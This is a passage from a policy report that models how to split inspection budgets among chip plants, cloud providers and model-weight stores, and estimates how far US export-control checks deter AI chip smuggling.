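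With a smaller budget, the defender should start by inspecting only the plant, where the first unit reduces damage from 100 to 80. The next 3.5 units should be split between the plant and the weight store until damage at each is down to 60. The provider becomes worth inspecting only after that, and it should then get about two-thirds of each extra unit because inspections there achieve so little. For the same reason, the defender would gain most from better methods at the provider. Doubling what a unit achieves there would lower worst-case damage to 43.9, compared with 44.9 for the same improvement at the weight store and 46.6 at the plant.

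The attacker can also guarantee expected damage of 49.2 by randomizing among routes and using the cloud provider about two-thirds of the time. Most violations could therefore occur at cloud providers even under the best inspection plan, but that wouldn't be a reason to send more inspectors there.

The split depends only on the ratios between the damages, so the defender doesn't need to estimate the absolute damage from each violation. But wrong ratios can make the split much worse. If weight theft did 120 units of damage instead of the assumed 80, this plan would leave worst-case damage of 73.8, compared with 53.6 under the best plan.

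The rule still works if detection doesn't rise linearly. If each extra unit detects a fixed share of the violations that earlier units missed, the best split is about 3.0, 2.9 and 4.1, and worst-case damage is 51.7.

### The linear program for larger networks

When routes share places, the defender needs a computer to find the best split. Tsai and colleagues wrote a linear program for this, which standard software can solve quickly. Let xₑ be the probability of a checkpoint on link e, r the number of checkpoints, and cᵢ the damage at target i. Let dᵥ be the chance that the defender catches an attacker who takes the safest way to place v. The program makes the worst-case damage D as small as possible under these conditions:

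- cᵢ(1 − dᵢ) ≤ D for every target i, so no attack does more than D in expected damage.
- The xₑ add up to at most r.
- dᵥ = 0 at every entry point.
- dᵥ ≤ dᵤ + xₑ for every link e from a place u to a place v.
- Every xₑ and dᵥ is between 0 and 1.

Tsai and colleagues maximise the value of the targets that survive, which leads to the same plan. The fourth condition replaces a search through all the routes. It applies to every link into v, so dᵥ can't exceed the chance of detection on the attacker's safest route to v. In the three-route example, the program gives the same split as before once we multiply xₑ in that condition by the detection added per unit and remove the upper limit of 1 on the units spent.

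The program is exact with one checkpoint, or with several if no route can meet two of them in the same round, as in the three-route example. Otherwise it adds probabilities that overlap. In the earlier example with three parallel links, it gives a worst-case damage of 0.4, but the best possible plan allows 0.444.

Tsai and colleagues proved that such errors always make the defender's position look better than it is. The program's D is therefore a lower limit on damage, and a defender who presented it as the maximum could understate the risk. On 1,000 small random networks, the program found the same plan as an exact method 84% of the time. On a simplified map of the Seoul subway, with 46 stations and 62 links, the program took less than half a second. The exact method took 275 seconds on the easiest version and failed to solve the others within 20 minutes.

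They also suggest turning the program's answer into a real plan by placing each checkpoint independently at random, using the program's probabilities divided by r. With ten checkpoints, this preserves at least 65% of the value that the best plan would. This guarantee may not limit the damage at all, because the preserved value includes targets that nobody attacked. In the three-route example, the targets are worth 240 in total and the best plan preserves 190.8. Preserving 65% of that would allow damage of about 116, more than any of the three attacks could do.

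### Is an inspection system only as good as its weakest part?

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into tasks such as checking declared uses of chips, looking for undeclared uses in known data centres, and searching for hidden data centres. A violator has to get past only one of these. They conclude that the system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest task.

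This claim is about detection, and it leads to a different plan from the equalising rule when violations differ in damage. Under the best split above, the provider is the weakest part, with a detection probability of 0.18. Moving budget there until all three parts had the same detection probability would raise worst-case damage from 49.2 to 71.4. The two approaches give the same plan if every violation does equal harm, as when any breach would end a treaty.

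Baker and colleagues allow two exceptions. One is that cheating at the weakest part may be so expensive that the violator accepts a higher risk of detection elsewhere. The chance of detection at the weakest part then understates the actual chance of catching the violator, which is a safe error for the defender.

Planning around those costs is less safe. Suppose secret chip production costs the attacker the equivalent of 30 units of damage. A defender who knew this could change the split to about 1.2, 4.6 and 4.2, with slightly more for the plant to break the tie. The attacker would then avoid the plant, and expected damage would fall by about three units, from 49.2 to 46.2. But if the attacker didn't care about the cost, an attack through the plant would do about 76 units of damage, 27 more than under the original split.

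The other exception is an attacker who commits several small violations instead of one large one. Suppose one part of the system would detect the full violation half the time. The attacker instead commits half of it under that part and half under another, equally strong part, and the two succeed or fail independently:

| How visible each half is | Chance of detecting at least one half |
|---|---|
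| As visible as the whole | 0.75 |
| Half as visible | 0.44 |
| Too small to notice | 0 |

In the last case, the weakest-part rule overstates detection, which is dangerous. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the violation threshold for each of two tasks at half the real limit. Two violations below the threshold then can't add up to one above the real limit. With three tasks, the same reasoning would require a threshold of a third of the limit. But a lower threshold means inspectors have to look for smaller groups of chips.

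The weakest-part argument applies to separate ways of cheating, but not to separate ways of detecting the same kind of cheating. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that could each cover every task, including features built into chips, sensors in data centres and whistleblowers. If three independent checks on the same task each have a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one of them works is 0.66. The defender can therefore strengthen a weak part by adding a different kind of evidence, although many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

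### Where stored weights fit into the network

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, so an attack could start with weight theft and continue through a cloud provider. Inspections at the provider would then give the defender a second chance to detect it. If the two checks fail independently, the best split in the three-route example changes to about 2.7 units for the plant, 4.8 for the provider and 2.5 for the weights, and worst-case damage falls to 45.7. The linear program would put the damage at 43.9 because it adds the two chances of detection.

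A defender shouldn't rely on this second chance, because the thief may already own chips or may give the weights away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it on a large scale. Under the split that relies on the provider, a theft that bypassed the provider would do 60 units of expected damage. The game should therefore include weight theft as a separate route.

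Copying also makes detection less useful. The defender may still be able to recover a stolen server months later, but can't be sure of recovering every copy of stolen weights. Detection prevents the damage only if it comes in time to stop the copy from leaving, though later detection may identify the thief.

If only some detections come in time, the defender should usually spend more on weights, even though each unit achieves less:

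| Share of theft detections that come in time | Units for plant, provider, weights | Worst-case damage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5, 3.6, 3.9 | 49.2 |
| Half | 2.2, 1.6, 6.2 | 55.3 |
| One fifth | 1.7, 0, 8.3 | 66.7 |

If none came in time, weight theft would do 80 units of damage however much the defender spent on detecting it.

Extra copies of the weights have the same effect. If two equally exposed stores hold the same weights, the defender has to split the units assigned to weights between them, so the second row applies. With five stores, the third row applies. Keeping fewer copies is therefore an alternative to buying more detection.

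Another option is to make stolen weights less useful. Halving the damage from theft would lower the worst case in the example to 39.5, compared with 44.9 from doubling detection. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company OPAQUE released a standard meant to do this. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it doesn't show how well the lock would resist a thief.

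Records of past thefts are little help in setting the figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

The usual scale for weight security is the five levels set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how a group with more than 50 participants is working on a standard for the highest level. The standard is meant to protect weights from the most capable states and cover cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain threats. A thief needs only one of these routes, so the equalising rule also applies within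 a single weight store.

Insiders are hard to guard against because they are already past many of the controls that stop outsiders. According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from its main security standard in May 2025. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The July 2026 version of the policy describes plans for central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would check for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems.

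The same policy recommends security close to RAND's fourth level for the whole industry once AI can automate or greatly speed up AI research, but Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching that level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in the company's view, some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind.

The risk of theft is a separate reason for common standards. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and the theft of any one would cause 80 units of damage. The developers detect theft in time to stop it with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A thief would target the third developer, causing expected damage of 72 units. Raising the first developer's probability to 0.9 wouldn't reduce that damage.

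Protection of model weights varies in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have promised to secure weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. An Illinois law will probably raise the minimum standard for the large developers it covers. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that, from 1 January 2027, these developers must have safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access.

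### Can one team of inspectors do all three jobs?

The example treats a unit of budget as something the defender can spend anywhere. In practice, each kind of place needs different work.

A chip plant is large, stays in one place and runs all the time, so it suits a resident inspector. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff inside contractors' factories. Resident inspectors can only be assigned in whole numbers and can't be moved between sites by a monthly lottery. If the three-route budget could only be divided into whole units, the best fixed split would be 3, 3 and 4, with worst-case damage of 51.

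Inspectors at a cloud provider mostly check who the customers are and compare their declared work with records of chip use. The workload grows with the number of customers, and it requires accountants and computing specialists more than people who know how factories run.

Model weights need continuous logging of who has access to them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, contrasts traditional audits, which show a system at one moment, with the automated, real-time logging that AI data centres need. An inspector who visits once a month could check that the logging works, but would usually arrive too late to stop a theft.

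Logging also has to be set up before it can detect anything. Suppose setup takes the first three units allocated to weights, and each further unit adds 0.1 as before. The best split is then about 2.2, 1.6 and 6.1, with worst-case damage of 55.1. Someone who judged logging by its first unit would see no benefit and might never set it up.

One budget can therefore pay for inspecting chip plants, cloud providers and stores of model weights, but one team probably can't do all three jobs. The defender should compare the jobs when setting the budget for a year or more. Within each job, the defender should choose targets at random where inspectors can move between them, such as when deciding which cloud providers to audit.

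### When the money can't move

Suppose three agencies have fixed budgets of five units for chip plants, three for providers and two for weights. Expected damage is 0 from attacking the plant, 51 from attacking the provider and 64 from stealing the weights, so the attacker steals the weights. The total budget is still ten units, but worst-case damage is 64 instead of 49.2.

Separate budgets replace the linear program's single limit on total spending with one limit for each route. This can never lower the worst-case damage, and raises it unless the budgets match the best split. Extra money reduces the worst-case damage only if it goes to the route with the highest damage. One more unit for the weights agency would reduce the worst case from 64 to 56, while one more for either of the other agencies would leave it at 64.

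Moving two units from the plant to the weights would do better than adding one unit, because it would reduce the worst case to 51 at no extra cost. If retraining and new equipment used up one of the two units moved, the worst case would be 56, which is still an improvement.

Agencies may not notice the problem from their own results. In this example, the plant and provider agencies would find no violations because the attacker is stealing weights. Each could present this as a success, and the provider agency could ask for more money to continue its inspections.

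Inside an AI data centre, responsibility is divided even more finely. Guo and Tomlinson describe customers who want to protect their data, model owners who want to protect their weights, and operators who have to protect the building's computers from malicious customers. Their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, staff and supply chain to a separate project. Each party has reason to pay for its own protection, but none of them compares the damage across all the routes of attack.

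Separate agencies could still reach the best split if a central body set the same damage ceiling for all of them. The formula for x uses only the ceiling and the figures for one route, so each agency can work out how many units it needs. If the agencies requested more than ten units in total, the central body would raise the ceiling and ask them to recalculate.

This gives each agency a reason to understate how well its inspections work. With a ceiling of 49.2, a provider agency that claimed each unit added 0.04 to the chance of detection, instead of 0.05, would receive 4.5 units instead of 3.6. The central body would need its own tests, such as staged violations, to check these claims.

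A government would also need a common measure of damage. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These levels could help a government compare the harm from a stolen model with the harm from secretly made chips, but it would have to turn them into ratios before using them to divide a budget.

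## What would today's inspection budgets guarantee, and would that deter?

Under plausible assumptions, US government inspections abroad could guarantee about a 7% chance each year of catching a company that diverts AI chips. The largest fine the law allows would deter a typical smuggler only if that chance were at least 20% to 33%. The 7% is a rough illustration because most of the figures needed to calculate it are unpublished. The true value could be below 1% or above 30%.

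### Inspectors and their budget

BIS carries out these inspections. Its enforcement unit had $87 million for fiscal year 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the unit had $122 million for 2026. He asked for $301 million for 2027.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
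|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 11 or 12 | 25 | 65 |

The officers abroad make end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether they are genuine and still have the goods. The latest count, in a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), is just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. The amendment lists 11 officers abroad in 2025, while Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) lists 12.

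With 11 officers, that is about 127 checks each. At the same rate, 25 officers would make about 3,200 checks a year, and 65 would make about 8,300. New officers may take a while to reach that pace.

These checks cover everything BIS controls, not only AI chips, and the officers are thinly spread. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes a single officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and assesses its staffing needs one year at a time.

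### How many chips smugglers divert

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, but the number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated smuggling through shell companies and cloud companies many times, with new random values each time for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later estimate for all chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

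Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two calculations. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

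The agreement between the two is reassuring, but the estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. Before any allowance for false claims, the 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling had come to light, or 2.8 million if only 10% had.

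Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

The CNAS and Epoch AI figures for 2024 are close, at about 140,000 and 169,000 chips. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch AI took its range for sales per seller from the CNAS model.

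### Putting the checks into the formula

When the defender draws sites at random and each check covers one site, guaranteed detection over a year is

(checks on AI chips ÷ places to cover) × sensitivity.

The amount of smuggling doesn't appear in the formula, consistent with the earlier result that the number of attacks drops out, but it does affect how much gets through. At 7% detection, inspectors would catch about 34,000 of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025.

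The 7% assumes that BIS makes 1,400 checks a year, spends 10% of them on AI chips, has 1,000 places to cover, and notices a diversion half the time. That is 140/1,000 × 0.5. Only the 1,400 comes from a published count. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | New value | Guaranteed detection per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% |
| Share of checks spent on AI chips | 2% | 1.4% |
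| | 50% | 35% |
| Places to cover | 300 | 23% |
| | 27,000 | 0.26% |
| Sensitivity | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| | 0.9 | 12.6% |
| Total checks per year | 3,200 (25 officers) | 16% |
| | 8,300 (65 officers) | 41.5% |

The number of places matters most because it is the least certain. The figure of 27,000 is the earlier upper limit on the number of sites with at least 760 H100s, the size at which the November 2026 rental rule applies. For sites just above 16 H100s, the upper limit was 1.2 million, and the guarantee would be about 0.006%. BIS could instead use its 1,400 checks to visit every data centre above 10 MW, since the world has at most an estimated 1,325, but smugglers would then use smaller sites.

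If distributors' records reveal diversions, inspectors would need to cover distributors rather than data centres. There are probably fewer distributors, but no complete public count of either exists.

Sensitivity is also unknown, but two cases suggest it may be low. In the Super Micro case, the Commerce Department allegedly inspected dummy servers. In the other, Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation of a broker's $120 million order because of its size, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among alleged diversions.

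The formula also assumes that BIS picks sites at random, whereas it usually picks a site because something about a sale looks suspicious. Targeting sites this way should catch more careless smugglers than random selection would, but a smuggler with convincing papers may face a much lower chance of a visit than the formula implies.

### The Chip Security Act and location checks

A bill close to passing in December 2026 could improve coverage without more visits. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by following their location or by monitoring stocks of them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act was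 not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The effect would depend on what the Commerce Department chose to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's three options as facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. Statements alone would add little, since a smuggler could sign a false one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so smugglers could know when to expect them. That version would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

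The chip industry's trade group called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply.

Nvidia has since announced a similar requirement. On 30 November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location, but it gave no start date. The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

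In the 7% example, suppose reliable location checks covered 600 of the 1,000 places. BIS could then make all 140 visits at the other 400, raising the chance of detection there to 140/400 × 0.5, or 17.5%. The guarantee for the whole network would also be 17.5% if the location checks caught at least that share of diversions at the places they covered. If 5% of the covered places stopped reporting for innocent reasons each year, and BIS visited each one to find out why, 110 visits would remain for the other 400 and the guarantee would fall to about 14%.

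But if BIS moved every visit away from the 600 places that report their location, a smuggler who could fake a chip's location would face no chance of detection there, compared with 7% if visits were spread evenly. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake locations. BIS would therefore have to keep making some random visits to these places.

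Georgetown University estimates that location checks based on signal timing are accurate to about 20 miles at best, a figure Voltgrid News also reports. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The checks also can't show who is using a chip, so they would miss a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia.

Fleet Intelligence would also miss older chips, because the signed reports it relies on work only with Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI assumes in its model that all the chips smuggled in 2024, and about half of those smuggled in 2025, were older than Blackwell. On that assumption, the tool would have missed these older chips even if every buyer had used it.

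### When a fine deters

Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty set out the standard condition for deterrence in *Compliance Quantified* (1996), a book on the mathematics of verification. Suppose a smuggler gains g if undetected, loses p if caught, and gets nothing by obeying the law. If q is the chance of being caught, smuggling pays on average only when (1 − q)g − qp is above zero, which means that

q < g/(g + p).

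| Penalty compared with gain | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Half | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 33% |
| Four times | 20% |
| Ten times | 9% |

With a 7% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 13 times the gain.

Free Press Journal reports that the maximum fine for breaking US export controls is twice the value of the transaction, or about $374,000 per violation. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler who buys $100 million of chips would gain $50 million to $100 million and risk a $200 million fine. The fine is two to four times the gain, so deterrence requires a detection probability of 20% to 33%. Prison sentences would lower the required probability for smugglers whom the United States can arrest.

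In the example with 1,000 places and a sensitivity of 0.5, guaranteeing a 20% chance of detection would take 400 checks a year on AI chips. Just over three officers could do that many at the 2024 rate, so BIS could do it now if AI chips were a high enough priority. With 27,000 places, it would take 10,800 checks a year and 85 officers, more than the 65 that BIS wants for all its work abroad.

Penalties for past offences can make up for a low yearly chance of detection. As Epoch AI points out, catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. If one detection brought a fine on everything a front company had ever diverted, a company that operated for four years would face about a 25% chance of paying it (1 − 0.93⁴). That is enough to deter when the fine is four times the gain. But a smuggler could close the company each year and open another. If BIS couldn't connect them, each company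 would face only a 7% chance of a fine, and only for one year's shipments.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty less attractive. If honest companies faced a 5% chance of the same penalty as violators, the detection rate needed to deter violations would rise from 20% to 24%. According to the House Rules Committee amendment, failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake.

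Rewards for informants could raise detection without more visits. CNAS recommends a scheme like the one run by the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. An employee who knows that the servers in a data centre are dummies may be more useful than another visit by an inspector.

### Smugglers who never pay

The largest recent penalties came from established companies, and Kessler cites $252 million from the equipment maker Applied Materials and $95 million from the software company Cadence. A shell company with no assets can close instead of paying. If BIS could collect from only one in ten of the smugglers it caught, a fine of four times the gain would deter no more than one of 0.4 times the gain, and deterrence would need a detection probability of 71%.

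A buyer in China may face no penalty, since Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal there. If the penalty p is zero, the condition is met only if detection is certain. Inspections can still stop a shipment, but the threat of being caught doesn't discourage the buyer.

Deterrence can still work if the buyer needs help from someone the law can reach. The parties the defender can punish must form a cut, meaning that every route to the buyer passes through at least one of them. Server builders with US business are good candidates for this cut, as are cloud companies that need Nvidia's permission to buy more chips. A single distributor with nothing to lose would break the cut by giving the buyer a route that avoids them all.

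A government that wants the chips badly enough can also pay these people more. If the penalty is four times a distributor's usual gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter the distributor. If a foreign government doubles the gain and the penalty stays the same, the chance must be 33%. The defender therefore can't set the penalty from market prices alone.

### What nuclear inspectors do

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists the plausible ways a particular state could obtain material for a weapon, and uses the list to decide what to inspect. It calls this method acquisition path analysis.

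Clemens Listner, Morton Canty and colleagues turned this into a formal game in a series of papers, including *Approaching Acquisition Path Analysis Formally* (2013). They first draw a network whose nodes are forms of nuclear material and whose links are ways to turn one form into another, such as misuse of a declared plant, a secret plant or an undeclared import. A computer then finds every path to weapon-usable material and ranks them by how attractive they would be to the state. Finally, the state chooses a path or obeys its agreement, while the inspectors choose where to spend their effort.

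The best way to divide a budget changes when the attacker can choose to obey. In the earlier example with ten units and three routes, the attacker always attacked, and the best split held expected damage to 49.2. Now suppose the attacker's gain on each route equals the damage, and the penalty for being caught is 180. The defender can deter all three attacks by spending about 1.8 units on the chip plant, 5 on the cloud provider and 3.1 on the weights. This uses 9.9 of the ten units and brings expected damage to zero. With a penalty of only 100, deterring all three attacks would take about 14.4 units.

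This plan depends on the attacker caring about the penalty. An attacker who didn't could do about 64 units of expected damage through the chip plant, compared with 49.2 under the original split. A defender who faces both smugglers and governments may have to deter smugglers less to limit the damage governments can do.

Two other ideas carry over from the nuclear work. The network includes secret plants as well as declared ones, because the official list of sites may be incomplete. The calculation also accounts for legal access. The 2013 paper shows how access affects the chance of detection on each path by comparing two hypothetical states with nearly the same nuclear industries, only one of which has accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The equivalent for AI chips would be to compare countries that let BIS make unannounced visits with countries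 that don't.

The nuclear method also depends on agreement about how much material matters. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount at which a bomb can't be ruled out, and it aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within about a month. There is no agreed amount for AI chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, while the US rental rule starts at about 760 H100s.
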